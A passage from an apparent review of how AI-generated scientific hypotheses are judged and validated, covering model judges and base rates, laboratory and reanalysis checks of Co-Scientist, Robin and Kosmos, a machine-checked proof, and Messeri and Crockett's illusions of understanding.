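The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas for effectiveness (6.00 against 4.83) but ended up scoring lower (4.13 against 4.78). The final difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better. Reviewers who see only an idea have to guess whether it would work, and they seem to have overestimated the AI ideas. Models have improved a lot since then, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

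The scores after execution are still opinions, but they are informed by results. That makes agreement with experts a doubtful target for a model judge. All the proposals in TASTE were AI-written, and early ratings of AI-written proposals held up badly in Si's study. A model that matched the researchers' judgments perfectly could have learned to overrate the same qualities.

### Why safe ideas score well

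These methods favor hypotheses that are close to what people already know or do. A grounding score is highest when the literature supports every step, including the conclusion. A surprise score is lowest for wording that the background leads the model to expect. Backtesting over six months can score only the ideas that somebody tested in that time, which in Theorizer's case were mostly the accurate laws rather than the novel ones.

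Another problem with comparing a model's choices with those of experts is that researchers choose hypotheses partly for practical reasons that don't make them true, such as being able to get funding, already owning the equipment, or expecting to finish before a contract ends. When Rajwal and colleagues call the other 15 candidates "incorrect", they mean that the paper's authors didn't pursue them. Some of those candidates may be true, and the one that was pursued may be false, since published findings often fail to replicate.

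*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies the comparison to whole fields. AI agents read the literature of four areas of computing research up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what each field published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the fields, and they found the general directions more easily than the concrete approaches researchers later took. This is useful to anyone who wants a model to work like a researcher in the field, but a proposal that nobody else thought of would count against the model on this test, even if it would have worked.

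Missing records cause a similar error. TruthHypo marks a pair as having no relation when its database records none. It would have marked fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome this way if its database had been built before Don Swanson connected them. In *HyGRAIL*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) search a materials database for missing links and warn that an unrecorded link isn't necessarily false. They still have to count such links as negatives when they test their system, because they have no list of relations shown not to exist.

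A laboratory that can run only one experiment may reasonably choose a safe hypothesis, the one most likely to succeed. But a safe hypothesis may teach very little even if it turns out to be true, and a scientist who wanted a new idea from the model would find the most useful ones near the bottom of the ranking.

### How many approved hypotheses would be true?

Suppose 5% of a system's hypotheses are true, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both true and false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses:

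- 50 are true, and the judge approves 40 of them.
- 950 are false, and the judge wrongly approves 190 of them.

The judge approves 230 hypotheses, of which 40, or about 17%, are true. Although the judge is right 80% of the time, an approved hypothesis is probably false, because false hypotheses far outnumber true ones.

In general, if a share *b* of hypotheses is true (the base rate) and the judge is right with probability *a* on both kinds, the share of approved hypotheses that are true is

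*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

With *a* fixed at 80%, the result depends heavily on *b*:

| Base rate | Where it might apply | Share of approved hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | TruthHypo's questions | 89% |
| 50% | A test with equal numbers of true and false claims | 80% |
| 5% | The example above | 17% |
| 0.06% | Random pairs of a chemical and an application | 0.2% |

The last base rate comes from Sun and colleagues, whose materials database records about 106,000 links among 191 million possible pairs of a chemical and an application. Some of the unrecorded links must be real, so the true rate is higher. A good model also wouldn't propose pairs at random. Still, a judge tested on a set where most answers are "yes" will look much better than it would in an open search. The same goes for a judge tested on picking the better of two proposals, since both may be bad.

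Overall accuracy can be misleading when few hypotheses are true. If 5% are true, a judge that rejects everything is right 95% of the time. The rate at which a judge approves false hypotheses matters most. In the example, a judge that caught 80% of the true hypotheses would have to reject about 96% of the false ones for half of its approvals to be true. If the original judge were joined by a second with the same accuracy and independent errors, 46% of the hypotheses both approved would be true, up from 17% with one judge. The second approval adds much less if the two judges are language models that share errors.

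A judge like this can still save a lot of work. Testing the 230 approved hypotheses would turn up 40 true ones, whereas finding 40 without a judge would take about 800 tests on average. This is useful if each test is a short computer experiment, but it helps much less with the memory hypothesis, where a single test might mean following hundreds of patients for three years. The judge also rejected ten true hypotheses, and if it favours safe ideas, those ten are likely to include the most original ones.

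## AI hypotheses and findings checked by experiment and reanalysis

An experiment can sometimes show whether a hypothesis is true, which ratings of plausibility can't do. Laboratories have tested drugs that AI systems proposed, and scientists have rechecked findings that an AI system drew from existing data. The best-known systems are Google's Co-Scientist, Robin from the non-profit FutureHouse, and Kosmos from the company Edison Scientific. *Nature* published studies of Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026. The systems' developers took part in most of the tests, but two researchers who didn't help build Kosmos have also checked some of its work.

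### How Co-Scientist chooses a hypothesis

Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, and the agents divide the work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe the main roles:

- The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the initial hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
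- The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It discards hypotheses with obvious flaws, looks for papers that bear on the rest, and splits a hypothesis into assumptions that it checks separately.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time and picks the better one. The leading hypotheses get a debate of several turns, while weaker ones get a single comparison.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the leaders, and the new versions join the tournament.
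- The Meta-review agent collects criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 and gains or loses points with each comparison. In the usual form of Elo, a hypothesis rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

so one rated 1,600 should beat a newcomer about 91% of the time. But the judge in these contests is Co-Scientist itself. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system worked, so its later hypotheses did better with its own judge. That doesn't tell us whether more of them were true.

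The experts who had set 11 of the goals ranked four AI systems' answers to them from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Gottweis and colleagues consider the comparison too small for firm conclusions, so the laboratory results matter more.

### The leukaemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer, then tested some of its suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs to test in the laboratory from 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, though there was already some evidence for all three.

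To see whether the system could find something newer, they asked it for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The idea wasn't wholly new, because other researchers had already explored KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, as stated in Co-Scientist's own review. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to inhibit each type of cell by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

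| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control cells, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, which is promising for one kind of leukaemia. But two of the other lines were harder to inhibit than the control cells. An effective dose for MOLM-13 would be nearly ten times the dose that inhibits the controls by half. The evidence that the other two drugs failed is also weak. Gottweis and colleagues report that these drugs had little effect on MOLM-13, the line on which KIRA6 did worst.

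They also tested seven drug combinations. Most of the drugs strengthened each other's effects in MOLM-13 cells, but the results were mixed in KG-1a cells, where some drugs worked against each other.

The experiments compared leukaemia cells with control cells, and drugs at different doses, but they didn't compare Co-Scientist's choices with drugs picked at random or by oncologists working without it. Many drugs that act on cancer harm cancer cells in a dish, so it is hard to say how impressive three out of five is. The oncologists also rejected 25 of the 30 candidates, so they may deserve some of the credit for the three.

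### The liver fibrosis targets

The liver study did compare the AI's suggestions with a researcher's. Liver fibrosis is scarring that builds up after long-term damage, and it has few treatments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering DNA sequence, might contribute to the scarring. Co-Scientist suggested three drug targets, and Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two others from the literature.

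The researchers tested all five targets on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory, in which they caused scarring with a protein. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against its third target didn't work and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't work either. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the researchers used the response to a single prompt rather than picking the best of many answers.

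Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the system chooses targets better than Peltz does. If two of the five targets were going to work regardless of who chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time.

One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it for liver fibrosis, though they also cite experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Co-Scientist's selection of the drug may have been useful, but earlier work had already suggested that it might work. However, Peltz chose one of his targets because of results in mice, and it failed.

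Vorinostat reduced the changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, by 91%, but this figure doesn't measure the reduction in scarring. The researchers added the drugs at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scars from forming, whereas patients usually see a doctor after scars have formed. The organoids also had no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases.

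### The Penadés case

Co-Scientist's most famous result involved no new experiment. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail to get into another bacterium, and it takes one from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The team had already worked out in the laboratory why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many different species. The shells can take tails from many different phages, and the tail determines which species they can enter.

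The team hadn't published this finding when they put the question to Co-Scientist. They chose a question with a known answer because a new one might take years to validate, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and that the company said it didn't.

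Nobody seems to have leaked the result to the system, but it did have a lot of help. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the team's research question, introduction and list of references. These included the team's 2023 paper on how these same elements take tails from phages to spread. At that time the team thought a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has since said that all the pieces were already published and that the system put them together.

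Gottweis and colleagues describe the prompt as "minimal background information", which somewhat understates the help it gave. Much of the answer was in the 2023 paper, and the missing step was to drop a restriction that the team had believed in. We can't tell from one correct answer whether Co-Scientist inferred that the restriction was unnecessary or failed to account for it and was right by luck.

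The result still has value. Don Swanson's fish oil hypothesis also combined other people's published findings, and if a colleague had suggested the right answer to Penadés a few years earlier, the team would have saved some time. The amount of time saved is less clear than the headlines suggest, because the ten years included finding the question and doing the experiments that confirmed the answer, while the two days produced only a guess. Without the laboratory results he already had, Penadés would have needed to test that guess and any others that looked as good.

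The case is effectively a backtest with one question. The answer was unpublished, so the system couldn't simply look it up. The evidence is still limited, because the team chose the question knowing the answer, and nobody has reported how Co-Scientist does on a large set of similar questions. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper".

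### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin covers more of the research process than Co-Scientist does, because it also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, a preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper by a year, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Given the name of the disease, Robin went through these steps:

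1. It reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. A language model ranked them, and the winner was a failure of phagocytosis, the process by which cells behind the retina swallow and clear away debris.
2. It reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve this process. A tournament judged by a language model ranked those too.
3. Human researchers tested five of the top candidates on a line of human retinal cells. Robin analysed the measurements and found that one drug, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis.
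4. Robin used these results to propose more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma, did best.

Y-27632 wasn't much of a discovery, because Robin's search had turned up a paper showing that it had this effect in cells from human donors. Ripasudil works in a similar way, and researchers had already suggested drugs of this kind for other eye diseases, including wet macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues claim novelty only for using them to improve phagocytosis in the dry form. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's makers accept that this isn't a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by a Go-playing program.

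The size of ripasudil's effect is in doubt. Robin and a human scientist analysed the same measurements and both found that the drug increased phagocytosis, but Robin put the increase at 7.5-fold and the scientist put it at 1.75-fold. Their steps were similar, except that the scientist also subtracted background signal. Ghareeb and colleagues report that this made little difference, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap.

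Ripasudil's advantage over Y-27632 is also uncertain, because the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. The researchers fed the cells fluorescent beads, which they had available, instead of the debris from light-sensing cells that Robin had recommended and that builds up in a real eye.

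The *Nature* version adds some stronger evidence. An update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on cells taken directly from human retinas, which are closer to a real eye than a long-established cell line. It also describes a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythms and has not yet been given to people.

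### Kosmos and its 102 statements

A scientist gives Kosmos an existing dataset and a broad objective, and the system alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. It ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists in the relevant fields to check 102 statements from three reports. Without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, the scientists redid the analysis or searched the literature themselves, then marked each statement as supported or refuted. The percentages below come from the paper, and the counts are calculated from them.

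| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The overall accuracy depends on the mix of statement types, and over half of the statements were results of data analysis, the type Kosmos did best on. A scientist reading the report probably cares most about the interpretations, such as why a treatment protects the brain, and eight of those 19 were wrong. With so few interpretations, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. We should expect interpretations to be somewhat less accurate because errors compound. If an interpretation needs one data result and one claim from the literature, and their errors are independent, both will be right only about 70% of the time.

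One of Kosmos's reports combined a sound analysis with an interpretation that the data couldn't support. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. It identified the same main change as the original researchers, and its estimates for the 15 chemicals that mattered most were almost identical to theirs. Kosmos also ruled out one explanation for the change. But as Mitchener and colleagues themselves point out, the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one time, and settling that point requires measuring how fast the brain makes and uses the chemicals.

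Even the 85.5% measures only how often results were reproduced from the same data. If the mice were unusual or the measurements were faulty, a second analyst would get the same wrong answer. The test also covers only three reports, which the company chose as representative.

#### An independent test

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, rechecked three hypotheses that Kosmos had drawn from public data on radiation. In each case they tested whether the genes Kosmos named did better than genes picked at random from the same data. If random genes do just as well, there is nothing special about Kosmos's choice. The table has four rows because one hypothesis concerned two genes.

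| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random picks that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protective protein | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | False |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts which breast cancer cells switch certain genes off after radiation | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
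| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts which of them switch other genes on | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| A set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | Ranks pairs of patients correctly 61% of the time (guessing gets 50%), in 248 patients | 1.7% | Uncertain |

The 12-gene set counts as uncertain because it passed one test and failed another. It ranked patients better than nearly all random gene sets, but 37% of random sets were linked to differences in risk at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that it mostly reflects how fast the tumour cells are dividing, which many gene sets would reveal.

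Nusrat and Nusrat's summary of one success, one uncertain result and one failure is roughly fair, but two of the verdicts are too firm. "False" is too strong for the p53 claim. With only four cell lines, the two rankings would match perfectly or be exactly reversed about 8% of the time by chance. Their test counted both directions, so even a perfect match would not have met the usual 5% threshold. The data do not support the claim and could not have refuted it, so Kosmos should not have presented it as a finding.

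"Well supported" may be too strong for CDO1. If 0.39% of 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1, that is 39 genes. A program that searches thousands of genes for a good predictor will find some that do this well even if none of them matters. Kosmos may also have chosen CDO1 based on the literature it reads, but the check used the same 16 cell lines Kosmos had used, a weakness Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. A new set of cell lines would be a much better test, because a chance pattern in the old data would be unlikely to appear again.

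### Why successes don't add up to a success rate

When a hypothesis survives a fair test, we have a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on who or what proposed it. Ripasudil's effect on retinal cells, for example, is no less real because an AI system proposed it. It is much harder to estimate from a handful of such cases how often a system's future hypotheses will be right.

People choose which hypotheses to test and which results to publish. Scientists had entered 203 research goals into Co-Scientist by February 2025, and the *Nature* paper reports laboratory validation for three problems. Many of the others were probably never meant for the laboratory, but outsiders can't tell how the rest would have done. Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin produce hypotheses for ten more diseases, but their preprint reports experiments on only one disease. It is also unclear how many drugs were tested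 in Robin's first round, since the preprint gives five and Rodriques and colleagues' post gives ten.

Suppose 100 laboratories each use a worthless system to pick five drugs, and one drug in ten looks active in a dish regardless of how it is picked. Any one laboratory has just under a 1% chance of getting three or more hits out of five, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 58%. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will see a success rate of at least 60%.

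There is no evidence that anything this extreme happened with Co-Scientist or Robin. To find out how often such a system is right, researchers could publish its full list of hypotheses in advance, test a random sample, run the same tests on some hypotheses chosen by experts or by lot, and report every result. Outsiders could do this with Robin, whose code is public. The review *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven AI scientist systems. Three are not open source, so other researchers can't easily rerun them to look for failures.

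Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist has little access to negative results because scientists seldom publish them. It could therefore recommend a drug that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without reporting the failure.

### From cells to patients

None of the drug experiments involved patients. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may break down in the body before it reaches them, damage other organs at the dose required, or fail because the tumour's surroundings protect it. Gottweis and colleagues list several of these problems and describe their experiments as a "viability check". Nature Asia's press release includes the same warning.

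Binimetinib was one of the three successes in the first leukaemia test, and concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar were enough in most of the leukaemia cell lines. But it had already done poorly in a clinical trial where doctors gave it on its own to patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease, in patients who haven't yet had chemotherapy. That might work better, but we can't tell from the cell experiment, because its results would have looked just as promising before the earlier trial.

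The laboratory test supported only the narrower claim that binimetinib inhibits these leukaemia cells, not the broader claim that it helps people with leukaemia. A summary that calls the drug "validated" makes it easy to mistake the first claim for the second.

### The validation bottleneck

AI systems can now produce hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them. This validation bottleneck is why Penadés's team used a question they had already answered. Gottweis and colleagues also write that testing Co-Scientist's hypotheses on a large scale isn't feasible.

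How long it takes to check a claim depends on the claim. Nusrat and Nusrat needed only public data and some code to compare Kosmos's genes with thousands of random ones. Robin's team went from the idea for the system to a finished paper in two and a half months, including the cell experiments. A trial of whether the invented blood-pressure drug slows memory loss would take years, and a faster model wouldn't shorten it because the patients would still have to age. Laboratory robots could speed up the work on cells, but the backlog would probably move to the later stages.

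Checking Kosmos's output is a bottleneck even when no laboratory is needed. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about four months to read the papers and do the analyses in a typical run. Checking all of it independently would take up most of the time Kosmos had saved. People will check the main conclusions and trust the rest, so it matters that interpretations were the least accurate type of statement.

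The system's ranking also matters more when few combinations can be tested. There are about 2.6 million ways to pair 2,300 drugs and two billion ways to combine three of them. No laboratory could try them all, so a system that suggests seven is attractive. Experiments on the top few candidates can show that some don't work, but if the ranking puts a good combination near the bottom, nobody will test it or learn that the ranking was wrong.

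### When a computer can settle the claim

Mathematics can avoid this bottleneck because computers can check proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed both the original and a later version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

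People didn't need to read all 17 million lines, which no one could do in a day. They need to check only that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the checking program works. They don't need to trust Claude or Alpöge, and the model's fluency and confidence make no difference. An invented step would make the check fail, whereas a reader might miss one in a long report about a drug.

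Unreported failures don't matter here either. This proof would be just as good if Claude had produced a thousand broken ones first. But a drug could look active in one experiment by luck, and learning that 99 similar drugs had failed would make that explanation more likely.

Computers can do some of the checking in other sciences too. A program can rerun Kosmos's code and confirm that a correlation comes out at 0.70, but someone has to take new measurements to find out whether the same correlation appears in other tumours, or whether a drug that clears beads from a dish will save anyone's sight.

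## Illusions of understanding in people who rely on AI

A report can be correct in every sentence and still leave readers believing they understand more about the world than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett call this an illusion of understanding. They worry that AI could lead to science in which "we produce more but understand less". They argue that some uses of AI carry this risk, not that scientists should avoid it altogether.

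### Four jobs for AI

Messeri and Crockett read recent publications on how AI might improve research and sorted the hopes they found into four roles:

- An Oracle searches and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses. OpenScholar and Co-Scientist would both count.
- A Surrogate supplies data that would be slow or expensive to collect, for example by answering survey questions in place of human participants.
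- A Quant analyses datasets that are too large or complex for people, as Kosmos does.
- An Arbiter judges finished work, by reviewing papers or predicting which findings will replicate.

Using AI in one role creates demand for the others. Surrogates produce more data than people can analyse, so scientists need Quants. The extra results lead to more papers, so scientists also need Arbiters to review them and Oracles to digest them. Messeri and Crockett quote a computer scientist who predicts a future in which "scientific research is mostly read by machines".

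In all four roles, AI is supposed to make up for human limits, mainly a lack of time and objectivity. Messeri and Crockett think this makes the tools unusually easy to trust. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective, called for careful thought, or came with a heavy workload, and research fits all three descriptions.

People also prefer explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative. Simplifying and quantifying tend to make people feel that they understand, which doesn't always mean they do. This may affect how people read the overgeneralised summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found. A summary that drops the dose, the placebo and the length of the trial is simpler and broader than the paper's abstract, so readers could find it more satisfying.

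### Mistaking access for knowledge

People rely on what others know. This works well as long as they keep track of who knows what, but often they don't. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told online participants about a scientific phenomenon. Participants who were told that scientists understood it well said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. So participants seem to have mistaken having access to an explanation for understanding the phenomenon.

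Internet searches have a similar effect. In several studies, people who had searched online for explanations overestimated what they knew themselves. In 2021, before today's chatbots existed, Matthew Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer found that students who answered test questions with help from AI also overestimated their own knowledge.

People overestimate how well they can explain the way something works more than they overestimate their knowledge of facts, such as the capital of Chad. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, and then to write out how they worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices.

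Something like this could easily happen to a researcher who asks an AI system about the invented blood-pressure drug. She reads that it relaxes the arteries by blocking a hormone, and feels that she now knows how it works. When a colleague asks whether it would be safe to combine it with another drug that acts on the same hormone, she has no idea, because she has learned only one sentence about the drug and where to find more.

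### The three illusions

Rozenblit and Keil studied the illusion of **explanatory depth**. In Messeri and Crockett's version, a scientist has a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and concludes that she understands the phenomenon. But a model can predict well from clues that have little to do with the cause. Suppose one clinic phones its patients to remind them to take their blood-pressure pills, and a model predicts who will respond to the drug mostly from which clinic they attend. Its predictions could be excellent without helping her understand how the drug works.

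**Exploratory breadth** concerns a whole field. If AI makes some questions much easier to study, scientists will tend to study those, and they may come to believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing. Messeri and Crockett compare this to the rise of online studies in social science. Questionnaires are easier to run online than observations of behaviour, so self-report measures became more common than behavioural ones. Similarly, a system that works from published papers could suggest hundreds of reasons why older patients' blood pressure stays high, but it might never suggest that they can't open the pill bottle, because a nurse may know this but nobody has published it.

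The **illusion of objectivity** is the belief that AI has no point of view, or that it can represent everybody's. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools reflect the viewpoints of their developers and training data. They draw on an older argument that when nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared outlook for a neutral one, and their assumptions became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined them. An AI synthesis of drug trials might discuss a drug's effect on blood pressure first and dizziness last because the trials did. Patients who have repeated falls might prefer the opposite order, but a reader could easily fail to notice that the order was a choice.

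Messeri and Crockett's worry is more convincing when applied to a community than to a single scientist. A single scientist has a viewpoint too, and a model trained on text by millions of people may well contain more viewpoints than she does. But a hundred laboratories with different blind spots will probably notice some of one another's mistakes. If they all consult the same model, they will share whatever blind spots it has.

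### Why greater accuracy isn't a cure

Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated models and fewer hallucinations won't remove illusions of understanding, and that more human-like tools may make them worse. The clearest example is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which a reader's mistake is about her own understanding. If a synthesis correctly states that a drug slows memory loss, she gains a true belief about the drug, but she can still be wrong about whether she could explain the effect, answer an objection to it, or predict what would happen in patients nobody has studied.

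A more accurate model may give a reader fewer chances to discover gaps in her understanding. If summaries often contain errors, a careful reader goes back to the paper, where she may find something she hadn't understood. She has less reason to look when errors are rare. The illusion of exploratory breadth doesn't depend on errors either, since a system could get every answer right without anyone noticing the questions it never raised.

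People who know that they don't understand something are under no illusion of understanding it. A mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true because a computer has checked the proof, while admitting that she doesn't know why it is true. A doctor who says "I've only read the summary" is under no illusion either.

Accuracy also matters a good deal, though it doesn't cure the illusion of understanding. Someone who overrates her understanding of a true claim will probably act correctly in ordinary cases and make mistakes in unusual ones. If the claim is false, she is likely to make mistakes in ordinary cases too.

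Messeri and Crockett think the risk may be low when scientists use AI within their own expertise, for instance to write code they could have written themselves with more time. The risk is higher outside their field, where they are less able to recognise a result that is too good to be true. They cite evidence that people also trust AI more when they work outside their expertise. People who don't know a field are also the most tempted to use a tool that can explain it in a few minutes.

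### Objections

The paper is a Perspective, a type of *Nature* article in which researchers argue for a view, and it relies on existing studies rather than an experiment of its own. Most of the studies that directly concern illusions of understanding tested ordinary people or students, often with search engines, rather than scientists with AI syntheses. The four roles come from publications about the potential of AI, whose authors are probably more enthusiastic about it than the average scientist. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge some of these gaps. Their questions for future research include whether expertise in a field protects people from illusions about it, and whether studies of trust in AI go out of date.

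Another objection is that scientists have always depended on one another, as Hardwig's 99 physicists did. Messeri and Crockett accept this and think that dividing up knowledge is good. On their account, dependence leads to an illusion only when people lose track of what they know themselves. A physicist who remembers that a colleague did the calculation hasn't lost track. Keeping track may be harder with a chatbot, because a colleague has a known speciality, while a chatbot answers questions about every subject in the same voice. This is a guess about psychology that only an experiment could confirm.

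These illusions may also arise with textbooks and colleagues. Messeri and Crockett concede that the illusion of explanatory depth isn't unique to AI, and that new research tools have always tended to crowd out other methods. They think AI is more dangerous because so many fields are adopting it and because people regard it as a superhuman partner. Since this is a difference of degree, a fair test must compare AI with other sources. If people overrate their understanding after reading an AI synthesis, that counts against AI in particular only if they overrate it less after reading an expert's review.

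Even if a chatbot's answer and a textbook chapter turned out to be equally likely to create an illusion of understanding, AI could still produce more illusions overall, because people can easily ask a chatbot every question that occurs to them in a day, while few would read a textbook chapter on each one.

### What each illusion predicts

To test the argument, we need to turn each illusion into a prediction that could fail.

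| Illusion | Prediction | What researchers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | After reading an AI synthesis, people overrate their understanding by more than they do after reading an expert's review. | How well people think they understand, and how well they can explain the subject without the text |
| Exploratory breadth | Scientists who plan their research with AI consider a narrower range of hypotheses but believe that they have considered just as many kinds. | The hypotheses they consider, and their own estimate of how much they have covered |
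| Objectivity | People judge a one-sided summary to be less one-sided when they believe that AI wrote it. | Ratings of bias for the same text under two labels |

Recent experiments on readers mostly weren't designed to test these predictions. Many examined whether readers can recognise AI text and whether they believe it.

### Can experts recognise AI abstracts?

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 people with some expertise in machine learning, most of whom had doctorates or were studying for one. Each participant judged one abstract for each of three machine learning papers that predate ChatGPT. Each abstract was the original, the original edited by a language model, or one the model had written from the rest of the paper. Some participants were told which kind they were reading, and the other 33 had to guess.

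The table shows how often participants guessed correctly, how confident they were on a five-point scale, and how much they trusted each kind of abstract. The trust score combines several ratings and runs from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral.

| Abstract | Correct guesses | Confidence in the guess | Trust when guessing | Trust when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 14 of 32 | 2.46 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
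| Human-written, AI-edited | 18 of 33 | 2.38 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 3 of 33 | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Overall, participants were right 36% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. They rarely judged an abstract to be entirely AI-written, so they missed nearly all of the ones that were. They were slightly more confident about those abstracts than about the others. The differences in confidence are too small to mean much, but confidence clearly didn't indicate which guesses were correct.

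One participant thought an AI-written abstract came from "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". This is only one comment, but it fits part of Messeri and Crockett's argument. They cite evidence that people defer to those who seem to understand a subject deeply. Fluent text can give that impression whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI involvement raised trust, even in abstracts written entirely by AI. Their figures don't really support the claim about AI-written abstracts, where trust was 0.51 among people who guessed whether AI was involved and 0.54 among those who knew. Only the second figure is significantly above neutral, but the difference between them is negligible. The increase in trust came almost entirely from abstracts that people had written or helped to write.

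The result was similar when participants saw all three versions of an abstract and picked a favourite. Of those who knew which version was which, 55% chose the AI-edited one, while those who didn't know showed no significant preference. People seem to have liked the idea of a human author with an AI editor at least as much as the resulting text.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models may be even harder to recognise. Akpinar and colleagues also didn't have participants compare the abstracts with the papers, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced.

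### Doctors and fabricated abstracts

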